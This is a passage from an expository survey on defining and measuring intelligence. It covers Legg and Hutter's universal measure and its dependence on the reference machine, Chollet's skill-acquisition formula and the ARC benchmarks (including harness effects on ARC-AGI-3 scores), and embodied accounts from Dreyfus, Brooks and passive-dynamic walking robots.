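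The choice of machine affects prediction much less than action. When Solomonoff's universal prior, on which AIXI builds, predicts a deterministic computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent learns nothing about the consequences of actions it never tries. Even for prediction, the invariance is weak. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that priors based on different machines can still make quite different predictions, and says the choice of machine is widely seen as a main challenge for the theory.

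### Pareto optimality

AIXI also has an optimality property that involves no weights. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever the prior. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any set that contains all the environments they consider.

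Suppose policy σ seems to be better than policy π. The two must act differently after some history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that replays that history, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as π does and no reward to any other. Policy π does better than σ in this environment, so σ isn't better everywhere. The argument works for any π, however foolish, and needs only environments with finitely many states.

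If two deterministic agents earn different rewards in at least one environment, each must earn more than the other in some environment. Hibbard's construction can give half the weight to either of those environments, so which agent scores higher depends on the choice of reference machine.

Leike and Hutter also limit the scope of Hutter's proof that AIXI approaches the best possible performance wherever a general agent can. The proof requires that a single policy can eventually do as well as possible in every environment in the set, and no policy can do this across all computable environments. An agent called BayesExp, which explores more than AIXI, does approach the optimum on average over time, whichever machine is chosen. But it has to take actions that it estimates are probably very damaging or dangerous. An agent can even approach the optimum in this sense by falling into an inescapable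 trap, where the best policy may be easy to find. Leike and Hutter say AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only as a theory relative to the choice of machine.

### No Free Lunch

Edmonds (2008), in *The social embedding of intelligence*, argues that a universal intelligence is impossible because learning is essential to intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer an earlier version of his argument, which was based on David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem. The theorem states that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Similarly, if every sequence of coin tosses counts equally, then after any run of heads half of the remaining sequences continue with heads and half with tails, so every rule for predicting the next toss is right half the time.

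Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem requires equal weights, and their measure uses unequal ones. They accept that some broader theorem might limit computable agents, but know of none.

Hibbard proved a version for intelligence itself. His environments are finite-state machines, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. The number of states lies between two limits, and all environments with the same number of states have equal weight. No environment returns to an earlier state or ends before the scoring period does, so each must have at least as many states as there are scored rounds. Under these conditions, every agent's score equals the plain average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if those rewards are 0 and 1.

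The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with the one environment that gives 0 instead and is otherwise identical. The agent can't tell the two apart before it reaches that state, and it never returns, so it can't use what it learns there. Hibbard thinks the ban on repeated states is realistic, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from repeating itself exactly. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

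Legg and Hutter are right that their measure weights environments unequally, but unequal weights alone don't answer the No Free Lunch objection. Hibbard thought it would be interesting to find a reference machine on which all agents score almost the same. Leike and Hutter found one for agents whose rewards count only for a fixed number of rounds, m. With two possible actions, their machine reads m extra random bits before each program and uses them to decide in which rounds to swap the actions. The agent's choices then make no difference to its expected rewards, so every policy is optimal. They consider this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits. The result also fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. Any reply to the objection therefore has to defend particular weights.

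### Occam's razor as a ground for the weights

Dominitz and Manski, who reject Occam's razor as a justification for the weights, trace part of the problem to the economist Milton Friedman. He advised scientists to choose between equally well-supported hypotheses by their simplicity and fruitfulness, and admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary. They object that he never explained why scientists should choose only one hypothesis when they could make predictions under every plausible one. They also suspect that superintelligent machines might disagree about what is simple, just as people do.

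Legg and Hutter argue that people already regard using Occam's razor as intelligent. This is a partial answer, because it doesn't require the world to be simple. A reference machine gives "simple" an exact definition, but each machine defines it differently, so having an exact definition isn't enough to determine which kind of simplicity an intelligent agent should prefer.

Decision theory, which Dominitz and Manski prefer, has two steps. The decision maker first discards every option that another option matches in all possible situations and beats in some, and then chooses among the rest. There is no uniquely best way to make that choice. Leike and Hutter's theorem about Pareto optimality implies that the first step discards no policy, so the ranking of agents depends entirely on the weights. One could follow Dominitz and Manski's advice to Friedman and report each agent's range of scores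 over several machines. On U and W, the specialist's score ranges from 0.001 to 0.25 and the generalist's from 0.041 to 0.216. These ranges overlap, so they don't settle which agent is more intelligent.

### Attempts to choose a machine

The obvious fix is to allow only natural machines, and Müller tried to define these mathematically. He noticed that his odd machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the odd one. Unnatural machines might therefore be those that are hard to imitate. He imagined a random walk in which each random bit turns the current machine into another that it can imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

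Müller proved that no such stable pattern exists for the set of all machines. He constructed an endless chain of machines, each more likely than the one before to lead to the next, so the walk can drift away and never return. He compares this to a computer virus that keeps making slightly altered copies of itself. Some restricted sets of machines have a stable pattern, but none is the natural choice, because renaming all the outputs gives another set that is just as good. Müller argues that the same ambiguity will arise in any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine.

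Leike and Hutter consider allowing only machines that can imitate a chosen reference machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. They object that this merely moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that a limit on interpreter length would exclude complicated dogmas more easily than simple ones. With an ε of one thousandth, the dogmatic machine needs about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary program. The interpreter in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, but that description is very short for a policy such as "do nothing".

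Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, add the requirement that the machine be symmetric. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and pair each environment with a mirror image that swaps rewards and punishments. A machine is symmetric if every computable environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image. Each agent also has a mirror image, which treats punishments as rewards and vice versa. On a symmetric machine, an agent and its mirror image have opposite scores, such as 0.3 and −0.3. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so it scores 0.

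This gives the scale a sensible zero point and excludes machines on which nearly all the weight goes to an environment that rewards everyone, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining machines over another. Alexander and Hutter prove that symmetric machines exist for any suitable way of encoding histories as bits. They construct them by starting each program with a keyword that specifies whether to reverse the rewards. This method works on any machine, including a skewed one. Suppose we apply it to W, and suppose also that the mirror images of A, B and C are no simpler than the originals and that both agents earn nothing in them. All the weights then halve, and the specialist still scores higher, 0.125 to 0.021.

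They also set a similar symmetry between actions as an exercise. This would neutralise an environment in which one particular first action leads to hell, because the equivalent environments for the other actions would have the same weight. But it wouldn't reduce the weight of an environment that punishes any *change* of action, because that environment already treats all actions alike.

Recent proposals mostly accept that someone has to choose a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option people can converge on because it stands out. People could still write programs in their favourite language, but its interpreter would count explicitly as part of their prior knowledge. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) fixes one reference machine to compare the work needed to reach the same goal from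 different starting points. It also cites earlier work by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, who started from one machine and looked for better ones. They wanted machines on which the most useful programs are short, which requires first judging what is useful.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explores a prior over universal machines. It concludes that if some machines are better suited to induction than others, no class of them can give arbitrary weights to universal machines or mixtures. Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice, since someone still has to decide how much weight each machine gets.

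### Results that hold on every machine

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory deal with the arbitrary choice of universal machine by proving only theorems that are true for every such machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) follows this practice. It concedes that it has replaced an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary machine, then proves its main theorem about the universal prior for all machines.

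Several results about universal intelligence meet this standard. In Leike and Hutter's setting, every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, and AIXI gets the top score on whichever machine it was built for. AIXI also learns to predict correctly how much reward its policy will bring as it follows that policy. None of these results determines which of two ordinary agents scores higher.

A ranking can survive a small change of machine if the gap between the scores is large enough. Moving from U to a machine within c bits of it can divide the leader's score by at most 2^c and multiply the other agent's by at most 2^c. The leader therefore stays ahead if its score was more than 4^c times the other's. The generalist's score on U is about 220 times the specialist's, so its lead is guaranteed to survive changes of up to 3 bits, but not 4.

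The full measure in Legg and Hutter's original form offers little more protection. It includes an environment that gives every agent the full reward, whatever the agent does. If this environment has a complexity of k bits, no agent scores below 2^(−k), so no agent can outscore another by a factor of more than 2^k. The guarantee then covers only machines that differ by less than k/2 bits. The environment is very simple, so k should be small on any ordinary machine, and few interpreters would be shorter than k/2 bits.

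Once someone has fixed a machine, which of two agents scores higher on it is an objective mathematical fact. Alexander and Hutter suggest that the dependence on the machine may even be useful, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. To measure intelligence at chess, for example, one could pick a machine on which chess-related environments have short programs. Hibbard instead wants the weights to reflect the physical world. He proposes environments written in an ordinary programming language, with limits on their length and with numerical actions and observations, so that agents can learn from similar cases as people do. Under both proposals, the choice of machine depends on the purpose of the measure, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

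## Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Some researchers think an exact definition of intelligence can't rest on performance alone. Two systems may do a task equally well even though one practised for ten hours and the other for ten years, or one worked out the answer and the other had it built in. These researchers define intelligence as how well a system turns limited knowledge and resources into new skill. Wang requires every intelligent system to work under these limits. François Chollet, an AI researcher who worked at Google when he published his definition, instead measures how much skill a system gets from the information it has.

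### Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang has defined intelligence since 1995 as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system adapts when it uses its past experience to predict the future and to divide its limited capacity among its tasks. Its resources are insufficient if its memory and speed are fixed while new tasks, some with deadlines, can arrive at any moment. Its knowledge is insufficient if nothing guarantees that what it has learnt will be enough for the next task. A program that sorts lists by a fixed method isn't intelligent by this definition, because it already contains everything its task requires.

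AIXI meets only half of this condition. It has to learn which environment it is in, but with unlimited computation it never has to ignore anything or act on a rough guess for lack of time. AIXI therefore falls outside Wang's definition, even though it has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence should not include a limit on resources. The limit is superfluous if all real systems have limited resources. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful form of computation, the limit would be wrong, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

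The second half of this reply is persuasive, since most people would call such machines intelligent. The first half is weaker because, even if every system faces limits, some cope with them much better than others, and a measure that ignores resources doesn't capture the difference. Legg and Hutter's measure does account for efficiency with data, since an agent that learns from little data starts collecting reward sooner and so scores higher. Their disagreement with Wang is about computation, while Chollet's objection concerns data and built-in knowledge.

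### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers had been measuring skill at particular tasks, such as chess and video games, when they should have measured the ability to acquire skills. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because people have to learn chess and could have used the same ability to learn something else. This inference fails for a machine, because an engineer can solve a problem from an IQ test and write the solution down as a program, which then produces the right answer without having any intelligence.

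Psychologists make a similar distinction. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces it to Raymond Cattell, who in 1943 separated fluid abilities, such as solving an unfamiliar problem, from crystallised ones, such as vocabulary. Fluid abilities decline with age while crystallised ones grow. Chollet is mainly interested in fluid abilities.

According to Chollet, developers can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge or by giving it more training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. With enough data, a program could handle almost any game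 by storing an action for every kind of situation in a table and looking up the closest match. Legg and Hutter would attribute intelligence to such a program if it did well in enough environments, while Chollet would attribute it to the process that produced the program.

### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet attributes intelligence to the learner, which he calls the intelligent system, and skill to the *skill program* that the learner produces for one task. In the Two Coins Game, the learner might watch some tosses and produce the rule "always guess two heads" as its skill program.

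His formula uses three quantities. S is the shortest skill program that reaches the required skill, and K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S from input x.

- **Priors (P)** are the share of S that the system contains before training: P = (K(S) − K(S | system)) / K(S).
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant information in each round of practice that the system hasn't yet absorbed, added up over all rounds and divided by K(S).
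- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share of S still missing if one has the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training: GD = K(S | training solution, system) / K(S).

The intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks, its scope, is then:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the required skill, and ω is the value the measurer places on reaching it. C is a course of practice that brings the system to that skill, p(C) is the probability of that course, and Σ is the sum over all such courses. A system that reaches the required skill only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

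Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2 for both, and GD is 0.3 for both. Ten rounds of practice contain the missing 800 bits. The fast learner absorbs them all the first time, so its E is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only 200 bits each time through the ten rounds, so it needs four passes to reach the same skill. It encounters 800 unabsorbed bits on the first pass, then 600, 400 and 200, a total of 2,000 bits, so its E is 2.

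A third system starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits and learns the rest in two rounds. Its GD can't be above 0.1, because it had only 100 bits left to learn. The table assumes that ω × θ is 1 and that every system is certain to succeed.

| System | Rounds | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Slow learner | 40 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| System with built-in knowledge | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.10 |

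The slow learner gets less than half the fast learner's score for the same skill. The system with built-in knowledge scores lowest despite practising least, because its knowledge raises P and lowers GD. A chess program that already contained all of S would score zero.

Chollet's definition of generalization difficulty (GD) conflicts with Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor. He argues that the simplest program that fits past data may discard information that the system needs later. In his example, a learner sees two labelled points, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule is that points above zero are true, but this mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly.

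In Legg and Hutter's puzzle 2, 4, 6, 8, the simplest rule that fits the four numbers also gives the expected answer, 10. Under Chollet's formula, the puzzle therefore has a generalisation difficulty of zero, and solving it adds nothing to a system's score. Chollet wants to exclude mere curve-fitting, but finding the simplest rule can be very hard, and his formula doesn't count that difficulty when the rule turns out to be right.

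The formula also depends on the reference machine, although less than Legg and Hutter's does, because program lengths appear in ratios instead of exponents. If S is a million bits long and two machines differ by a 1,000-bit interpreter, P changes by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The choice of machine matters more for short solutions, and for E, where every round of practice can add its own error.

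Nobody can compute K, so the formula is a guide for designing tests. Chollet offers it as one useful definition among several. The definition leaves out computing power, time, energy and risk, though he suggests that others could add them. A machine can therefore score as high as one that learns the same game with far less energy, which Wang would probably not accept. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

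### Why human innate knowledge sets the standard

Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so we can speak of general fitness, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. He thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. They solve packing puzzles easily in two dimensions, with difficulty in three and hardly at all in four.

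He concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. A fair comparison must also account for priors. Since calculating P is usually impractical, he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and basing the test on what people know from birth. To identify this knowledge, he uses Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that describes innate assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and geometry. The test should avoid acquired knowledge, including language and even arrows.

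Chollet deliberately gives up a single universal scale, but his formula is general enough to measure intelligence over tasks that matter to octopuses. Those scores wouldn't be comparable with human ones, and a machine that excelled only at tasks nobody values would score zero. Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on a decision about which environments count most, made through the choice of reference machine, but Chollet makes his decision openly through the scope and ω.

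### The ARC tests

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1) alongside his definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. People wrote the 1,000 tasks by hand, and 200 were kept secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

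He acknowledged that the test didn't quantify generalisation difficulty and that nobody had checked whether scores predicted success at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts the early results. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the secret tasks by brute-force search. The best competition score reached 53.5 per cent in 2024, using a method that trains the model further during the test. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, and that year's winning team scored 24 per cent on it.

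Developers eventually found a way to train models for these tests too. A model can generate new tasks of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times over. The Foundation believes this happened with leading models, intentionally or not. ARC files store colours as numbers. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 without mentioning ARC or its colour code, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

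Accuracy is also a poor guide to efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

### What changed when the tasks became interactive

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for competitions.

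In 2019 Chollet suggested scoring test-takers by how much feedback they need before they can reliably solve a task. The new version similarly counts actions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the release, expressed the hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above the human level. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent.

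Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. An agent that completes the first three levels at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. An agent that completes all five with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. Efficient learning counts for so much in the test that an agent that finishes a game slowly can score lower than one that gets stuck partway.

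According to the Foundation, humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person can complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### From below 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent

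The best model at release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent.

In September 2026 the Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for several levels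 of reasoning effort. The table shows four of them, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

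With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would still need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved. Astra's result is strong evidence against that expectation and against the idea that it succeeded by trying everything.

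But actions measure only E, the experience that a system needs within a game, and not P, its prior knowledge, which a model like Astra gains in abundance from training. Chollet wrote in 2019 that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes shouldn't take it. Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from learning what such games are like. A score of 99.9 per cent therefore shows that Astra learns new games of this kind from very little experience, but not how efficiently it uses what it already knew. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence comparable to a person's. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

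The action count also leaves out computation, and a model can reason for any length of time between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost for this reason. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. By this measure people were still roughly twenty times as efficient, and the difference would be far larger if one counted only the energy their brains used.

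### What counts as the agent

The model was the same in both of Astra's tests, so the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes mainly from how the harness handled its memory. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

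In agent-environment terms, the same model in a different harness is a different agent, because the same history of play leads to different actions. Legg and Hutter's measure would score the two agents separately. Chollet's formalism also counts a learner's internal state, and the way it updates that state, as part of the learner, so a test that erases the state after every move changes the learner. Where to draw an agent's boundary is also a formal problem, discussed in a later section.

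The Foundation had reasons for keeping the harness simple. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers had built with some of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. In such a case, much of the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the harness. The Provider Adapter's memory features aren't specific to these games, and human testers also kept their memories between moves, so it seems the fairer basis for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness remains better for comparing models from different companies, because it is the same for all of them.

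Many reports mixed scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

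## Intelligence as the skill of a body in its surroundings

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around the model. Embodied theorists think that human and animal intelligence similarly depends on the body around the brain and the surroundings that body acts in. Legg and Hutter's measure does not treat the body separately. It defines an agent as a rule for choosing actions, so legs, eyes and hands are part of the environment, if they appear at all.

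People make three different claims under the name of embodiment:

- A body shapes intelligence. What a creature notices and learns depends on what its body can do.
- A body does part of the work. Its shape and materials produce behaviour that a controller would otherwise have to compute.
- There is no intelligence without a body.

In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus uses an example from Maurice Merleau-Ponty to illustrate how a body shapes intelligence. Mountains are tall for us, and whether we can cross one depends on what our bodies can do. The example doesn't show that a creature without a body has no intelligence. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) proposes that stronger claim as a hypothesis, although it counts simulated bodies as well as physical ones. A later section covers the evidence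 for this hypothesis.

### Dreyfus on relevance and know-how

In the 1960s most AI researchers tried to make computers intelligent by storing facts and rules in them. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, believed that a few million facts would give a computer common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls thinking that the real difficulty was picking out the relevant facts, not storing them. If someone carries a kettle to another room, the water in it moves too, but the colour of the kitchen walls stays the same. A program that keeps a description of the world has to work out which parts of it to revise after every such change, which is a version of the frame problem.

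Minsky suggested giving a program descriptions of typical situations, called frames. The frame for a birthday party would list only the facts that normally matter at one. Dreyfus objected that the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party. To work out which facts are relevant to recognising the party, it would need another frame, then another to select that frame, and so on without end. The objection works against programs that select every frame by further rules, but it doesn't rule out a system that has learnt to recognise situations without rules, as Dreyfus thinks people do.

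Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, describes five stages through which an adult learns a skill from an instructor. A novice driver follows rules about things that anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, and has to learn its sounds from examples because words don't capture them. A competent driver notices so many potentially relevant things that he has to choose a plan to decide which to ignore, and he feels responsible if the plan goes wrong. A proficient driver sees at once that he is taking a wet bend too fast but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator, while an expert also sees what to do and does it.

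Dreyfus finds the same progression in chess. A novice counts the value of the pieces, while a grandmaster can play at five to ten seconds a move without a serious drop in quality, which leaves little time for analysis. By one estimate, a master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position.

On this account, rules help people start learning a skill, but the skill doesn't consist of rules. Someone who knows a city well doesn't consult a mental list of routes, because past experience has changed how the streets look to them. Merleau-Ponty called this loop between acting and perceiving the *intentional arc*. He also thought that people and higher animals tend towards a *maximal grip* on their situation, as when we step back from a painting until we can see both the whole and the details. A good tennis player feels whether a stroke is getting closer to the best one, but can't say exactly what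 angle the racket should be at.

Dreyfus argues that people can aim at something without representing it. He compares the player to a child searching for a hidden object while someone calls out "hot" or "cold". The person giving the clues has to know where the object is, so Dreyfus uses a theory from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman to explain how the brain could guide the player without such knowledge. In this theory, experience changes the connections in the brain so that its activity behaves like a ball rolling towards the nearest low point in a hilly landscape. Movements that take the activity downhill feel right, and no part of the brain needs a description of the low point.

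In *Doing Without Representation*, Webber asks why Dreyfus insists that such skilled coping involves no representation. People in a lift shuffle until they are a certain distance apart. Their culture determines that distance, but they neither plan it nor know what it is. This shows that they don't consciously represent the distance, though their brains may still represent it. Dreyfus concedes that one could call Freeman's low points representations in a very weak sense, because they incorporate past experience, so part of the dispute is about what the word "representation" means. His point about rules holds whether or not the low points count as representations.

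### Why learning would need a body

The argument so far does not require a body. Dreyfus uses simulated neural networks to show how a system can learn from experience without storing rules or particular memories. He thinks their weakness is generalisation. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a network may treat a new case as similar to an old one for a reason its trainer never intended.

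According to Dreyfus, people avoid this problem because they have similar brains and bodies. Innate brain structure limits how they can respond to what they see. Their bodies determine what they encounter early and often, especially things within reach. They also come to treat situations as alike when the same response brings similar satisfaction in each. A network without up or down, front or back, or an emotional response to failure would be very unlikely to pick out the same similarities as people do.

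In Dreyfus's account, the body plays a similar role to Legg and Hutter's reference machine, because it makes some generalisations easier than others. People already have bodies, so no arbitrary choice is needed. But the human body favours generalisations that suit humans, so it offers no basis for a universal scale.

Dreyfus also concludes only that a system without a body would cope badly in our world and look hopelessly stupid to us. His argument leaves open whether it could cope well somewhere else. He was also writing in 2002 about what was probable, and a network might learn second-hand, from what people have written, which things humans treat as similar.

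### Brooks's robots and the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, arrived at a related view by building robots. Many earlier robots used their sensors to construct a model of their surroundings, planned from that model and then carried out the plan. If something moved in the meantime, the model was wrong. Brooks's 1991 paper, which has the same title as Dreyfus's later one, describes robots that keep checking their sensors instead. Dreyfus quotes Brooks's slogan as "the best model of the world is the world itself".

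Brooks divided control into layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. The engineer gets each layer working before adding the next. A higher layer can override some signals in a lower layer, which otherwise keeps running.

Rodney Brooks's robot Allen had three layers of control and a ring of sonar sensors. The lowest layer treated each echo as a push away from the object that caused it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. Suppose a box is half a metre to Allen's left and a wall is one metre to its right. The push from the box is four times as strong as the push from the wall, so Allen moves right until the pushes balance halfway between them. If someone takes the box away, Allen has no map to correct, and its movement changes as soon as the echoes do.

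Allen's second layer picked a random direction every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes, which made the robot wander without hitting things. The third layer looked for distant places and steered towards them. It overrode the random direction, but the lowest layer still kept Allen away from obstacles.

*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's later reply to critics who accused him of banning representation altogether. He said that he rejected only traditional AI representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, and that a robot could contain partial models of the world. He needs to allow partial models because sensors can replace a model only for things they can detect now. A robot that has to return to a charger in another room, for example, needs some record of where the charger is.

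Brooks also argued that AI research should start from mobile robots. Oren Etzioni answered in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this research. Operating systems and databases are also real environments, and experiments in them take less money, effort and expertise. A program can check a file's current state instead of relying on an old copy, just as Allen relied on fresh echoes. Using the world as its own model therefore requires access to the world, but not necessarily a physical body.

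### How body shape can replace computation

Allen's controller still had to calculate a direction from the echoes. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued in 1999 that a suitable body can make some calculations unnecessary. As Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embodied Intelligence*, Pfeifer and Scheier held that an animal's or robot's movement results directly from how the body's structure interacts with its surroundings, as well as from central commands. Shape, friction and the distribution of mass therefore all affect movement.

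Pfeifer and Josh Bongard developed the idea in their 2006 book *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*. One of their examples is a robot hand with elastic tendons and soft fingertips. When the controller closes the hand, the fingers bend around the object. A stiff hand would need a controller that measured the object and calculated a position for each finger.

Walking gives a clearer test because engineers can measure the energy it takes. Toys that walk down a ramp without a motor have existed since at least 1888. In the late 1980s the engineer Tad McGeer used the same principle to build a machine with knees and a very humanlike gait. Gravity supplied the energy, and the lengths and weights of the parts determined the movement. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes the first such walker with only two legs that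 could move freely in three dimensions.

These machines stop on level ground. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, therefore replaced gravity with small amounts of power in three robots, built at Cornell, Delft and MIT. The Cornell robot has no motor at the hip, and its knees have only latches. A step works as follows:

1. The left leg swings forward freely, and a latch locks its knee when the leg is straight.
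2. Switches under the left foot detect that it is about to land.
3. The controller releases a spring that extends the right ankle and pushes the robot forward.
4. A motor pulls the right foot back and reloads the spring.
5. The controller unlocks the right knee, and the right leg swings forward.

Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004) report in an earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, that the Cornell robot's controller has 68 lines of code and receives roughly ten bits of information per step. By contrast, Honda's humanoid robot Asimo constantly monitors and controls the angle of every joint.

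To compare walkers of different sizes, engineers use the cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance)

The Cornell robot has a mass of 13 kg and weighs about 127 newtons. It walks at 0.4 metres per second and uses 11 watts, including the electronics, so it uses 11 / (127 × 0.4), or about 0.2, joules to move each newton of its weight one metre. The corresponding mechanical figure counts only the useful work that the muscles or motors do.

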